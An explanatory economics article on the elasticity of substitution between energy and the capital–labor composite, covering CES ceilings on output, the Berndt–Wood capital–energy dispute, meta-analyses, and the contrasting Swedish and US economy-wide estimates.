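# The Elasticity of Substitution Between Energy and Capital or Labor

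## What the elasticity measures and why its value matters

The elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs, written σ (sigma), measures how easily producers can replace energy with capital and labor. If σ is high, an economy short of energy can maintain its output by using more machines, better buildings and more hours of work. If σ is zero, nothing can replace the missing energy, and output falls by the same percentage as the energy supply. The parameter appears in models of oil shocks, carbon taxes and resource depletion, and recently in the debate over how fast artificial intelligence could make the economy grow. Published estimates range from almost zero to above one.

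Home heating is a simple example. A household that wants its rooms at 20 degrees can burn more fuel or install more insulation. Suppose fuel becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to insulation, and the household, keeping the same temperature, changes its mix so that the ratio of insulation to fuel rises by half a percent. Its elasticity of substitution is then 0.5. For a whole economy the definition is:

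σ = (percentage change in V/E) ÷ (percentage change in p_E/p_V), at constant output

Here E is the quantity of energy, V is the capital–labor composite (capital and labor treated as one input), and p_E and p_V are their prices. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also use σ to describe how prices respond to quantities. If one input becomes 1 percent scarcer relative to the other, its relative price has to rise by 1/σ percent for buyers to accept the new mix. That is a 2 percent rise at σ = 0.5 and a 50 percent rise at σ = 0.02.

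The elasticity depends on how long people have to adjust. On the day the fuel price rises, a household can do little beyond drawing the curtains to keep heat in. Within a year it can insulate the loft, and over thirty years it can replace the house. An economy can also adjust by moving workers and capital from industries that use a lot of energy to industries that use little. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024), in *What if?*, studied what Germany would lose if Russian energy imports stopped. They point out in the *Appendix to "What if?"* (2022) that this movement can raise the economy-wide elasticity over time even if no single production process becomes more flexible.

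### From fixed proportions to constant cost shares

At σ = 0, the Leontief case, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions. In Trammell and Korinek's example, nobody buys more left shoes than right shoes, however cheap left shoes become. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of energy leads producers to cut its relative quantity by 1 percent, so each input keeps a constant share of costs. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is between zero and one. When σ is above one, production could in principle continue without any energy.

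In the German study, Bachmann and colleagues considered a 10 percent fall in the supply of gas, oil and coal, which made up about 4 percent of national expenditure. Under Leontief, output also falls by 10 percent, because a tenth of the country's workers and machines have no energy to work with. Under Cobb–Douglas, output falls by 4 percent of 10 percent, or 0.4 percent. At σ = 0.04, a value they chose as deliberately pessimistic, output falls by about 1.5 percent. So for a shock of this size, an elasticity near zero gives a result much closer to Cobb–Douglas than to Leontief.

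A rough check came in late summer 2022, when Russia stopped most of its pipeline gas deliveries. German gas consumption fell by about 20 percent, yet GDP grew by 1.8 percent in 2022 and shrank by only 0.3 percent in 2023. Over the four quarters from mid-2022, the spring 2022 forecast by Germany's main economic institutes was 1.9 percent above actual output. Bachmann and colleagues treat that gap as an upper bound on the damage from the cutoff, since other shocks hit Germany in the same period.

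### The CES function

Most of the literature works with a production function in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Economists call it the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. Written relative to a base year, it is:

Y/Y0 = [(1−θ)(V/V0)^φ + θ(E/E0)^φ]^(1/φ), with φ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, and the subscript 0 marks the value in the base year, so each ratio equals 1 in that year. θ (theta) is the energy cost share in the base year, or spending on energy divided by the value of output. The exponent φ (phi) depends on the elasticity σ. It is −1 at σ = 0.5, −4 at σ = 0.2 and −49 at σ = 0.02. As σ approaches 1, φ approaches zero and the function approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, (V/V0)^(1−θ) × (E/E0)^θ.

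θ describes the base year only. After that the cost share can move, and which way it moves depends on σ. If competitive firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the share follows from the CES function. In the notation used here, the equation that Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, derive becomes:

energy cost share = θ × [(E/E0)/(Y/Y0)]^φ

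When σ is below one, φ is negative, so the share rises whenever energy use falls relative to output. As described above, when energy becomes 1 percent scarcer relative to V, its relative price rises by 1/σ percent. Spending on energy relative to spending on V therefore rises by roughly 1/σ − 1 percent, which is 1 percent at σ = 0.5 and 4 percent at σ = 0.2. At σ = 1, the price and quantity effects cancel.

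People spent a larger part of their income on food when food was scarce, as Trammell and Korinek note. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that the share of US private business income paid to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent as computing power became far more abundant. Energy's cost share rises and falls with its price over the short to medium run. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, take this as evidence against Cobb–Douglas at those horizons, since under Cobb–Douglas the share would not change.

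Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the capital–labor composite. It is a different parameter from the elasticity between capital and labor, which is 0.3 to 0.7 in the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite, and from the elasticity between the tasks that make up production, which they set at 0.3.

### The ceiling on output when energy is fixed

Suppose the energy supply stays at its base-year level while capital and labor grow without limit. In the CES function, E/E0 is then 1 and the energy term is simply θ. If σ is below one, φ is negative, so (V/V0)^φ shrinks toward zero as V grows. Only the energy term remains, and output approaches

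Y/Y0 = θ^(1/φ) = θ^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ = 0.5, φ = −1 and the function becomes a weighted harmonic mean. With θ at 5 percent, Y0/Y = 0.95 × (V0/V) + 0.05 × (E0/E). If V grows without limit with energy fixed at E0, the first term approaches zero and the second stays at 0.05, so output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

The table gives the results for other elasticities, all with θ = 5 percent and fixed energy.

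| σ | Output when V grows tenfold | Energy cost share at that point | Ceiling as V grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06 times | nearly 100% | 1.06 times |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | nearly 100% | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 34% | 20 times |
| 0.65 | 8.1 times | 15% | 260 times |
| 1 | 8.9 times | 5% | none |

At the two lowest values of σ, output has already reached its ceiling by the time V has grown tenfold, and further investment in anything other than energy adds almost nothing to output. From σ = 0.5 upward, the tenfold column changes much less. A tenfold increase takes about a century at a little over 2 percent growth a year, so for familiar amounts of growth it makes little difference whether σ is 0.65 or 1. The difference is large for much bigger expansions. When V grows a hundredfold, output is about 44 times its base level at σ = 0.65 and 79 times at σ = 1, and the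 gap keeps widening as V grows further.

The high ceilings are also sensitive to θ. Raising θ from 5 to 10 percent lowers the ceiling from 260 to about 72 at σ = 0.65, but only from 1.06 to 1.05 at σ = 0.02.

Partha Dasgupta, Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory behind this ceiling in the 1970s, in response to the book *The Limits to Growth*. Groth (2015), in *Natural resources and economic growth*, sets out their argument that with σ below one, output per unit of the resource has an upper bound, however much capital there is. They had in mind a resource such as oil, whose use must eventually decline toward zero. Output must then decline toward zero too, unless technology improves. In the borderline case, Cobb–Douglas, production still needs some of the resource, but output per unit of it has no upper limit, which is why theorists of the time studied that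 case so closely.

Groth warns that if an economy's ratio of capital to resources grows without limit, σ may eventually become very different from anything in past data. This warning applies to every number in the last column of the table, because calculating the ceiling means assuming, for convenience, that σ stays constant far beyond any observed input mix.

### Why a small cost share can mislead

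Energy takes up only a few percent of costs in rich countries, and it is tempting to conclude that it cannot hold back growth by much. For small changes the inference is sound: with θ at 5 percent, losing 1 percent of energy costs about 0.05 percent of output. The trouble is that at low σ the share does not stay small. Bachmann and colleagues give in their appendix an approximation that separates the two effects:

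percentage loss of output ≈ (energy cost share × percentage cut in energy) + ½ × (change in the share × percentage cut in energy)

In the German case at σ = 0.04, a 10 percent cut in energy raises energy's share in the CES function from 4 percent to about a third. Most of the 1.5 percent loss comes from that increase.

Bachmann and colleagues also use this relation in reverse. Losses well above their estimates would require spending on gas to rise from 1 percent of national expenditure to about 20 percent, which they consider unreasonable. This test is useful for any model of an energy shortage because people usually have better intuitions about spending shares than about elasticities.

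The same σ can imply a mild effect in one setting and a severe one in another. With σ = 0.04 and a 4 percent cost share, a sudden 10 percent energy shortage reduces Germany's output by 1.5 percent. With the same two values, the ceiling formula implies that an economy with fixed energy could never produce more than about 14 percent above its present output. The 14 percent figure is not a forecast, because 0.04 applies to the first year after a shock and σ rises with time. But the cost share is 4 percent in both calculations, so it could not have revealed the difference on its own.

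### Substitution, energy-saving technology and energy supply

An economy can produce more without being held back by energy in three ways, and σ describes only one of them.

σ measures substitution, which means choosing a different mix of inputs with technology that already exists. For example, a household might buy ordinary insulation because fuel has become expensive. Substitution has a cost, which in this case is the price of the insulation.

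Energy-saving technical change increases the output from each unit of energy. Groth cites Dasgupta's figure that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took nearly seven pounds of coal in 1900 and less than one pound by the 1960s. The CES function represents this change with an index, A_E, that multiplies energy, E, so output depends on effective energy, A_E × E. Growth in energy supply, from new wells, reactors or solar farms, increases E itself.

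The ceiling formula shows how the three fit together. Once effective energy can change, the ceiling becomes:

Y/Y0 = θ^(−σ/(1−σ)) × (growth factor of effective energy)

If A_E and E both double, the ceiling at σ = 0.2 rises from 2.1 to about 8.5 times base-year output. The elasticity limits how far output can outgrow effective energy, but it does not limit effective energy. Even with σ near zero, an economy can grow indefinitely if A_E × E does, though it cannot grow faster than A_E × E for long. Trammell and Korinek state the general rule that when inputs are strong complements, output growth converges to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input.

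In practice the three tend to happen at once. When Russian gas stopped, German firms found other suppliers, which is a change in supply. They also imported energy-intensive products, which counts as substitution for Germany, although the world as a whole cannot import them.

Substitution and technical change are the hardest pair to separate because high prices encourage both. Hassler and colleagues model a fixed number of researchers who can work either on saving energy or on making capital and labor more productive. When energy becomes scarce, more of them work on saving energy and progress elsewhere slows, a process called directed technical change. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), the same economists conclude that US data imply a very low σ in the short run but considerable substitutability in the long run, and that innovation accounts for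 the difference. Their work also points to a risk in borrowing elasticities from the literature. A long-run estimate may already include the effect of innovation, in which case a model that combines it with a separately growing A_E counts the same energy savings twice.

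## Industry studies from 1975 to 2008

After the oil shock of 1973, economists tried to determine how expensive energy would affect investment. If manufacturers respond by buying more efficient machines, capital spending rises and limits the damage. If they instead cut back on both machines and energy, the damage is greater than energy's small share of costs would suggest. In this literature, two inputs are substitutes when a higher price for one raises demand for the other, and complements when it lowers that demand. The "gross complements" of the previous section are defined differently, requiring only that σ be below one.

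### The dispute over capital and energy

Berndt and Wood (1975), in *Technology, Prices, and the Derived Demand for Energy*, fitted a translog cost function to annual data on capital, labor, energy and materials in US manufacturing from 1947 to 1971. This flexible function allows a separate elasticity for every pair of inputs, including negative ones. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in the price of energy reduced its use by 0.5 percent, an own-price elasticity of −0.5. They also found that energy and labor were substitutes, but energy and capital were complements. Berndt and Wood (1977), in *Engineering and Econometric Approaches to Industrial Energy Conservation and Capital Formation*, used the same data to estimate that in 1971 a 1 percent rise in the energy price reduced demand for capital by 0.31 percent, a cross-price elasticity of −0.31.

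Griffin and Gregory (1976), in *Intercountry translog model of energy substitution responses*, applied the same method to manufacturing in nine industrial countries in 1955, 1960, 1965 and 1969. They left out materials because they lacked reliable data on them. For the US, they estimated the elasticity of capital demand with respect to the price of energy at +0.13, which makes capital and energy substitutes. With only 36 observations, the estimate was imprecise. They reported a US elasticity of energy demand with respect to the price of capital of +0.15, and Berndt and Wood calculated a range of −0.13 to +0.43 around it.

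Griffin and Gregory attributed the conflicting results to differences in time horizon. Annual data from one country mostly reflect how firms run their existing plants. A comparison between countries should come closer to the long-run response, because firms have had time to build different plants where energy has been expensive for decades.

Berndt and Wood attributed the discrepancy to the omission of materials. When energy becomes more expensive, a manufacturer may buy more efficient machines, but it may also do less of the processing itself and buy more finished parts, which reduces its total need for capital, labor and energy. A study that omits materials measures only the first response. To correct for this, Berndt and Wood took the +0.13 estimate and subtracted energy's share of the cost of the three inputs (13 percent) times the price elasticity of demand for the three as a bundle.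 They had no estimate of this elasticity, so they tried three values. At 0.5 the corrected figure is +0.065, at 1 it is zero, and at 1.5 it is −0.065. If the bundle and materials combined in Cobb–Douglas fashion, with materials at 65 percent of costs as in the US data, the elasticity would be 0.65 and the corrected figure about +0.05. Even the highest of their three values explains less than half of the gap between +0.13 and −0.31.

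Broadstock, Hunt and Sorrell report in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect* (2007) that Griffin pointed out in 1981 that the Berndt–Wood data still show capital and energy as complements when materials are left out. They also cite a count of 38 different capital–energy elasticities that researchers had estimated from those data, ranging from −3.94 to 10.84.

Broadstock and colleagues collected more than 200 estimates from about 100 papers. Most are Allen elasticities, which divide the cross-price elasticity by energy's cost share. The division keeps the sign but makes the number much larger and more erratic. The median estimate was 0.38 in cross-sections, 0.24 in panels (which follow several countries or industries over time) and −0.43 in time series. It was 0.48 in studies limited to capital, labor and energy, and −0.11 in the rest. Either the type of data or the inclusion of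 materials could explain these differences, but simple averages cannot separate the two because time-series studies also included materials more often.

There is a more deflating possibility, which Broadstock and colleagues take from the economists Frondel and Schmidt. In a translog cost function, the cross-price elasticity of capital with respect to energy equals

β/s_K + s_E

where s_K and s_E are the cost shares of capital and energy and β is a fitted coefficient. If β is close to zero, the answer is roughly energy's cost share, whatever the technology. Adding materials to total costs shrinks both shares, which makes a negative result more likely. David Stern, an energy economist, objected that cost shares are themselves a product of technology, and that studies without materials are biased all the same.

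### Cross-price and Morishima elasticities

Part of the quarrel came from asking one number to answer two questions. The cross-price elasticity gives the change in the amount of capital. The Morishima elasticity gives the change in the ratio of capital to energy, again when only the price of energy changes and output stays constant. The two are linked by a simple formula:

Morishima elasticity = cross-price elasticity − energy's own-price elasticity

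In the 1977 estimates for US manufacturing, the cross-price and Morishima elasticities have opposite signs. Energy's own-price elasticity is −0.573 and the cross-price elasticity of capital with respect to the price of energy is −0.314, so the Morishima elasticity is −0.314 − (−0.573), or +0.26. If energy becomes 10 percent more expensive, firms use about 5.7 percent less energy and 3.1 percent less capital. Capital and energy are therefore complements by the cross-price measure, but firms use less energy per unit of capital, as an engineer would expect.

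Berndt and Wood split firms' response to a higher energy price into two parts. First, firms substitute capital for energy, which alone would raise capital demand by 0.126 percent for each 1 percent rise in the energy price. But the combination of capital and energy has also become more expensive, so firms shift toward labor and materials, which lowers the use of both capital and energy by 0.440 percent. Because this second effect is the same for both, it does not change the ratio of capital to energy.

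Thompson and Taylor (1995), cited by Broadstock and colleagues, recalculated 148 Morishima elasticities from earlier studies and found that only four were negative. The average was 1.01 when the price of energy changed. They also found no difference between time-series and cross-sectional estimates on this measure.

Neither measure is the σ of the previous section, which compares energy with the other inputs taken together. That σ can be recovered from energy's own-price elasticity. At constant output, cost-minimizing firms that use less energy must use correspondingly more of everything else, and the algebra gives

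σ = −(energy's own-price elasticity) ÷ (1 − energy cost share)

An elasticity of −0.573 and a cost share of about 4 percent give a σ of about 0.6. "Everything else" includes materials as well as capital and labor, so it doesn't match V exactly. Still, the data behind the most famous finding of complementarity imply fairly easy substitution from energy to labor and materials.

### The meta-analysis by Koetse, de Groot and Florax

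Koetse, de Groot and Florax (2006), in *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand*, gathered 156 Morishima estimates from 21 studies and 155 cross-price estimates from 20. They calculated many of the Morishima estimates themselves with the formula above. The Morishima estimates ranged from about zero to 4. The cross-price estimates all lay between −1 and 1, and about 35 percent of them were negative.

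Koetse and colleagues then ran a meta-regression, which relates earlier estimates to features of the studies that produced them. The Morishima elasticity was 0.264 for a time-series study that did not allow for technical change. It was 0.248 higher with panel data and 0.570 higher with cross-section data. Allowing for non-neutral technical change, which saves some inputs more than others, added 0.380. They interpreted time-series estimates as short run, panel estimates as medium run and cross-section estimates as long run. They consider studies that allow for non-neutral technical change better specified, so they included the 0.380 in their preferred value for each time horizon.

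| | Time series (short run) | Panel (medium run) | Cross-section (long run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morishima, 2006, adjusted | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.64 to 1.14 | 0.70 to 1.73 |
| Morishima, 2006, without the 0.380 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Morishima, 2008, base case | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Cross-price, 2006, adjusted | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.04 to 0.37 | −0.09 to 0.20 | 0.27 to 0.77 |

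The 2008 row is for the journal version, *Capital-energy substitution and shifts in factor demand* (Koetse, de Groot and Florax, 2008). *Interfuel Substitution* (Stern, 2009) quotes its base-case values as 0.216, 0.592 and 0.848. These are close to the 2006 values without the 0.380 adjustment, which suggests that the adjustment accounts for most of the difference between the two versions. Short-run values cited as 0.64 and 0.22 may therefore come from the same meta-analysis. In the 2006 version, the short-run and medium-run cross-price elasticities were statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the 2008 estimates pointed to substitution in every region and period.

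The adjustment makes sense because an estimate that mixes innovation with substitution can lead to the double counting described in the previous section. But there is little evidence for the size of the adjustment. Only five of the 21 studies the paper lists, with 11 of the 156 Morishima estimates, allowed for non-neutral technical change, and three of those five covered farming or food processing.

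The long-run step is no sturdier. It rests on two cross-sections, one of US manufacturing in 1971 and one of US agriculture in 1982, and neither allowed for non-neutral technical change. The value of 1.21 is therefore a sum of coefficients from different studies, and no study in the sample estimated it directly. (The list also classes 28 estimates from the single year 1958 as time series, which looks like a slip.)

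Using 1.21 as σ in the ceiling formula would also be a mistake. Subtracting the adjusted Morishima values from the cross-price values gives own-price elasticities for energy of roughly −0.5, −0.8 and −0.7. If energy's share of cost is small, σ between energy and all other inputs would be slightly above 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. This inference is rough because the two sets of values include different adjustments, but it illustrates that a capital–energy elasticity above one is compatible with a σ below one.

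The sample has other limits. Most of the studies use US data, chiefly on manufacturing, and the Morishima estimates use no data from after 1986. Koetse and colleagues excluded developing countries. They also dropped Morishima estimates that were significantly negative, because they held that theory rules them out. Stern notes, as do Broadstock and colleagues, that negative values are possible with more than two inputs, so dropping them probably raises the average.

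Cross-sections may also not measure the long run. Stern points out that time series can capture long-run relationships if the variables move together over time, and that panels and cross-sections may give higher values simply because their larger samples reduce bias. Broadstock and colleagues credit Miller (1986) with pointing out another problem, that places with expensive energy specialize in products that need little of it. A cross-section counts this specialization as substitution, but, as with Germany's imports in 2022, the world as a whole cannot do the same.

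Publication bias may matter too, and the 2006 regression has no term for it. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues examined 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. The average fell from 0.9 to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias, the use of cross-country data and a common omission in the estimating equations. Nobody can apply that correction to energy, but two of the three problems could plausibly also affect energy studies.

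Even so, neither version of the meta-analysis supports a long-run capital–energy elasticity near zero. The lower confidence limit was 0.70 in the 2006 version, and the base case for cross-sections was 0.85 in the 2008 version.

### Later industry and firm-level estimates

*Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020), a later international study of broad industrial sectors, directly estimates the elasticity between energy and all other inputs. Its estimates range from 0.27 to 0.44, with a preferred value of 0.41, which is lower than the 0.6 implied by the old US data but still far from zero. The study uses CES functions, and Lagomarsino (2020), in *Estimating elasticities of substitution with nested CES production functions*, advises caution with such estimates because these functions impose restrictive assumptions.

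The best-identified estimates for labor and energy come from France. Bretschger and Jo (2021), in *Complementarity between labor and energy*, followed manufacturing firms from 1994 to 2015 and measured how each firm's ratio of energy to labor changed with the relative price of the two. Because the price a firm pays for energy may depend on its own decisions, they used national fuel prices weighted by a fixed fuel mix for each firm. They estimated an elasticity between 0.61 and 0.80 and rejected a value of one in 14 of 18 industries. They call this strong complementarity, meaning an elasticity below one, but firms in their data still replace energy with labor when energy becomes relatively expensive.

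Their model also relates the elasticity to jobs. With wages fixed, the percentage change in a firm's labor demand is

−(η − σ) × energy cost share × percentage rise in the energy price

where η is the price elasticity of demand for the firm's product and σ here is the labor–energy elasticity. Suppose η is 2, energy is 5 percent of costs and its price rises by 10 percent. The firm then cuts labor by 0.65 percent if σ is 0.7, and by 0.9 percent if σ is 0.2. The French data agree with the prediction: in *Complementarity between labor and energy* (2024), the published version, the job losses from higher energy prices occur largely at firms with limited capacity to substitute.

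Martin (2023) also studied French manufacturers and estimated that the own-price elasticity of their energy demand was around −0.4, and that most of the adjustment came within the year. This is not an elasticity of substitution, because a firm can also save energy by producing less. But it suggests that individual firms respond faster than the very low short-run values for whole economies would imply.

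Estimates from outside the rich countries are higher and much more scattered. *Substitution and price elasticity estimates using inter-country pooled data*, a 2006 article, covers paper, iron and steel, and aggregate manufacturing in several developing countries and the US. Energy's own-price elasticity ranges from −0.80 to −1.76, and the labor–energy elasticity from 2.61 to 7.11. The capital–energy elasticity ranges from −1.96 to 9.80, so its sign varies.

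Estimates from newer data also differ in sign. *Estimating Energy Substitution Parameters in GTAP-E*, a UK trade department draft by Humphreys, O'Reilly and Prendiville marked as not suitable for publication, estimates Allen elasticities between capital and energy for 30 OECD countries from 2000 to 2016. The estimates are 0.60 for machinery and electrical equipment, 0.08 for a group of mostly non-traded services, and −0.63 for food, wood, chemicals and textiles as a group.

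## Economy-wide estimates since 2011

Economy-wide estimates include the movement of workers and capital between industries as substitution, while industry studies miss it. Two groups of economists have made economy-wide estimates using nearly the same production function, a CES function that combines energy with a Cobb–Douglas mix of capital and labor. One group estimated the elasticity of substitution between energy and this mix (σ) at about 0.65, and the other estimated it at almost exactly zero.

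### Two centuries of Swedish growth

Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, added energy to Robert Solow's 1956 growth model to examine how energy could have been decisive in the Industrial Revolution yet make up such a small part of costs today. In Solow's model, an economy invests a fixed share of its output in capital, and a fixed share of its capital wears out each year. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so investment eventually only replaces what wears out, and the capital stock stops growing. After that, income per person grows only if technology makes labor more productive.

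Stern and Kander added effective energy, A_E × E, to Solow's growth model, with σ below one. When effective energy is scarce, another machine adds little output because there is little energy to run it. Investment stops being profitable at a low level of capital, and improvements in labor productivity barely raise output. If effective energy stays fixed, output eventually stops growing, as in the ceiling formula above. Capital is also a limited replacement for energy because building and maintaining it takes energy. When effective energy is abundant, the energy term in the CES function shrinks toward zero and the economy behaves as in Solow's model.

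In Sweden, the value of energy fell from around 90 percent of GDP in 1800 to just above 10 percent in 2000. Stern and Kander count firewood, workers' food and animal fodder as energy, along with modern fuels. They define gross output as GDP plus the value of energy, so energy made up about half of gross output in 1800. The fall in energy's share rules out Cobb–Douglas in a single-sector economy, but it is consistent with a σ below one if effective energy grew faster than output.

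Stern and Kander estimated σ from annual data for 1853 to 1998. They fitted two equations together, one for output and one for the ratio of energy's cost share to that of capital and labor. In some versions, energy-saving and labor-saving technology each improved at a constant rate. In others, the rates could change in 1900 and 1950, which fitted the data better and gave slightly lower elasticities. Across all versions, σ was between 0.64 and 0.69.

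They thought these values might be somewhat too high. Their estimates imply that labor-saving technology deteriorated before 1900, which is hard to believe, and this result disappeared when they imposed a lower σ. Their simulation of the Swedish economy also put energy at 41 percent of gross output in 1800, compared with 51 percent in the data, and a lower σ would be one way to close that gap.

In the simulation, if Sweden's energy use had stayed at its 1800 level, GDP per person in 2000 would have been 42 percent of its actual level. Without energy-saving technical change it would have been 24 percent, and without labor-saving technical change 28 percent. If the quantity of energy, its quality and energy-saving technology had all stayed at their 1800 levels, income per person would have fallen to a third of its 1800 level, because a growing population would have shared the same effective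 energy. Stern and Kander acknowledge that these scenarios are unrealistic in keeping saving, population growth and other innovation on their historical paths, since all three would have changed in response.

Growth in effective energy was the main source of Swedish economic growth until about 1950, and labor-saving technology was the main source after that. In the journal version, Stern and Kander (2012) add that energy still contributed to growth in the later period.

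The falling cost share could also reflect a shift between sectors. Sweden may have had a traditional sector in which energy made up most of the costs and a modern sector in which it made up little. As the modern sector grew, energy's share of costs in the whole economy would have fallen even if σ was 1 in both sectors. Stern and Kander concede that this explanation is hard to refute. Their main evidence against it is the oil shocks of the 1970s, when substitution was clearly difficult in the short run.

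### Sixty years of US data

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson's *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an early draft of their 2021 article, used annual US data from 1949 to 2009. It counted only coal, oil and natural gas, and excluded fuel for private cars because GDP does not include the value of people driving themselves. Fossil energy's cost share was about 3 percent in 1949. It jumped after the first oil shock, fell from 1981 to the late 1990s and then rose again.

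Hassler and colleagues rearranged the cost-share equation from the first section, with effective energy in place of E, to calculate energy-saving technology for any assumed σ:

A_E = (Y/E) × (s_E/γ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here s_E is the energy cost share and γ is a constant that affects only the level of A_E. At σ = 0.02 the exponent is about −0.02, so doubling the cost share lowers A_E by only 1.4 percent, and A_E is almost the same as output per unit of energy, Y/E. At σ = 0.8 the exponent is −4, so doubling the cost share divides A_E by 16.

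To estimate σ, Hassler and colleagues assumed that energy-saving technology and capital–labor technology each grow at a constant average rate, plus a random shock every year. They then chose the σ that made the data most likely, in practice the one that kept the shocks small. Their estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so the usual 95 percent interval extends to about 0.03. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler and colleagues use 0.02, taken from the 2021 article. The change from the draft makes almost no difference because the calculated A_E is nearly the same for any σ below 0.05.

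The draft also shows that higher values of σ imply implausible changes in energy-saving technology. With σ = 0.8, A_E rises by more than 50,000 percent between 1980 and 1998 and then collapses, and its growth rate has a standard deviation of 63 percentage points a year. This happens because fuel prices soared in 1973 but firms kept using about as much fuel, whereas with σ at 0.8 they should have cut back sharply. The model can match this only if energy-saving technology suddenly became much worse, so that firms needed more fuel just when it became expensive.

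Känzig and Williamson found a similar result using a different method. Energy prices and energy use affect each other, so simply comparing them can mislead. To isolate price movements that come from the supply side, they used energy price shocks as instruments. They estimated a US elasticity of 0.026 at a quarterly frequency, which changed little with different shocks and sample periods. Their finding makes it less likely that the near-zero result comes from the assumption that technology moves smoothly.

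### Why the two estimates differ

Suppose energy becomes twice as expensive relative to V, the capital–labor composite, and over the following decade energy use per unit of V falls by 29 percent. With no technical change, these numbers imply σ = 0.5. But they are equally consistent with σ = 0 and a 41 percent improvement in energy-saving technology relative to capital–labor technology. In the CES function the relation is:

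E/V = constant × (p_E/p_V)^(−σ) × (relative A_E)^(σ−1)

where relative A_E is energy-saving technology divided by capital–labor technology. Each year of data adds one such equation, but it also adds one new unknown, that year's relative A_E. Any σ other than 1 therefore fits the data perfectly with some path of technology. To estimate σ, economists have to assume something about that path.

Stern and Kander assumed that technology follows smooth trends that change at most twice in 150 years. Anything that departs from the trends, such as a price spike, goes into the error term, so the estimate of σ depends largely on slow movements in quantities and cost shares. If expensive energy in the 1970s led engineers to design better boilers, the trends could not change in 1973 to reflect this. Some of the resulting savings would probably be counted as substitution, which would raise the estimate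 of σ.

Hassler and colleagues assume that the cost-share equation holds exactly every year, with no error term, and attribute to technology whatever substitution cannot explain. Their estimate of σ therefore depends on changes within a single year, when fuel use hardly responds to prices. The invention of more efficient boilers raises A_E, their measure of energy-saving technology. A_E also rises when a factory waits two years after a price rise and then installs an efficient boiler that was already on the market, although this is substitution by the definition used here. Their σ is best understood as a same-year elasticity, and their A_E as a mixture of innovation and delayed substitution.

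The two estimates also use different data. A Swedish farm household that burned wood and fed horses in 1860 had different options from a US factory in 1975. But even with the same data, the estimates would probably differ because of their different treatments of technology.

*Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change*, the source of the 0.41 estimate in the previous section, lets technology vary freely by country, sector and year instead of assuming that it follows a smooth path. It uses shift–share instruments to find changes in input use that should be unrelated to technology. These instruments predict the change in each sector from wider changes, weighted by the sector's initial make-up. If the wider changes also affect a sector's technology, the estimate is still biased.

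The elasticity σ may also have changed over time. Çakır Melek and Orak (2023), in *Technology and Energy Substitution*, studied the US from 1963 to 2019 with five inputs: equipment, structures, skilled labor, unskilled labor and fossil energy. Over that period the stock of equipment grew about 80-fold and that of structures about fivefold. When they let the elasticity between equipment and energy vary, it rose significantly from the mid-1970s, and changes in input quantities could then explain most of the movement in energy's cost share. They suggest that some of what Hassler and colleagues call energy-saving technical change may instead be easier substitution between equipment and energy.

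This reading is reasonable, but the identification problem remains. Letting the elasticity change over time makes the model about as flexible as letting A_E change over time. It is hard to tell from the data whether a new machine uses less energy because technology improved or because firms became better at replacing energy with machines.

### Directed technical change and the long run

With σ near zero, nearly all long-run energy saving must come from A_E. Hassler and colleagues calculated that A_E grew by 0.15 percent a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.44 percent a year from 1973 to 2009. It grew fastest from 1973 to 1981, at 3.69 percent a year, as fuel prices rose, and slowed to 1.80 percent a year from 1982 to 1998 as they fell.

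At such a low σ, A_E is almost Y/E, so the take-off is nearly the same as the faster rise in US output per unit of fossil fuel after 1973. That rise could also reflect a shift toward services or a switch to nuclear power and renewables. Känzig and Williamson checked the changing structure of the economy and the growth of renewables, and concluded that neither could explain the pattern.

Faster growth in energy-saving technology seems to have come at the expense of growth in capital–labor technology. In the medium-run US trends that Hassler and colleagues estimated, each percentage-point drop in the growth of capital–labor technology went with a 1.23-point rise in the growth of energy-saving technology. They interpret this as directed technical change.

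This trade-off determines energy's cost share in the long run. A 1 percent improvement in A_E raises output by s_E percent, and a 1 percent improvement in capital–labor technology raises it by 1 − s_E percent. Moving researchers from one to the other stops being worthwhile when

1.23 × s_E = 1 − s_E

which gives a cost share of 45 percent. Consumption then grows by 1.07 percent a year even though oil use shrinks toward zero. When Hassler and colleagues replaced oil with coal or a renewable source, which takes labor to produce but does not run out, the long-run share was 29 percent and growth was 1.9 percent.

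Hassler and colleagues revised the 45 percent figure in a 2019 version, estimating that fossil energy's share would rise to a little below 10 percent, or to 100 percent if innovation could not shift toward saving energy. In the 2021 article, they likewise conclude that consumption can keep growing under ever-rising energy prices, with a modest energy share. Short-run σ was close to zero in all three versions. By the formula above, a share of 10 percent requires a trade-off of 9 to 1 instead of 1.23 to 1. The long-run result therefore depends much more on how easily research can shift toward saving energy than on σ, and a single country's postwar history is weak evidence of how easily it can.

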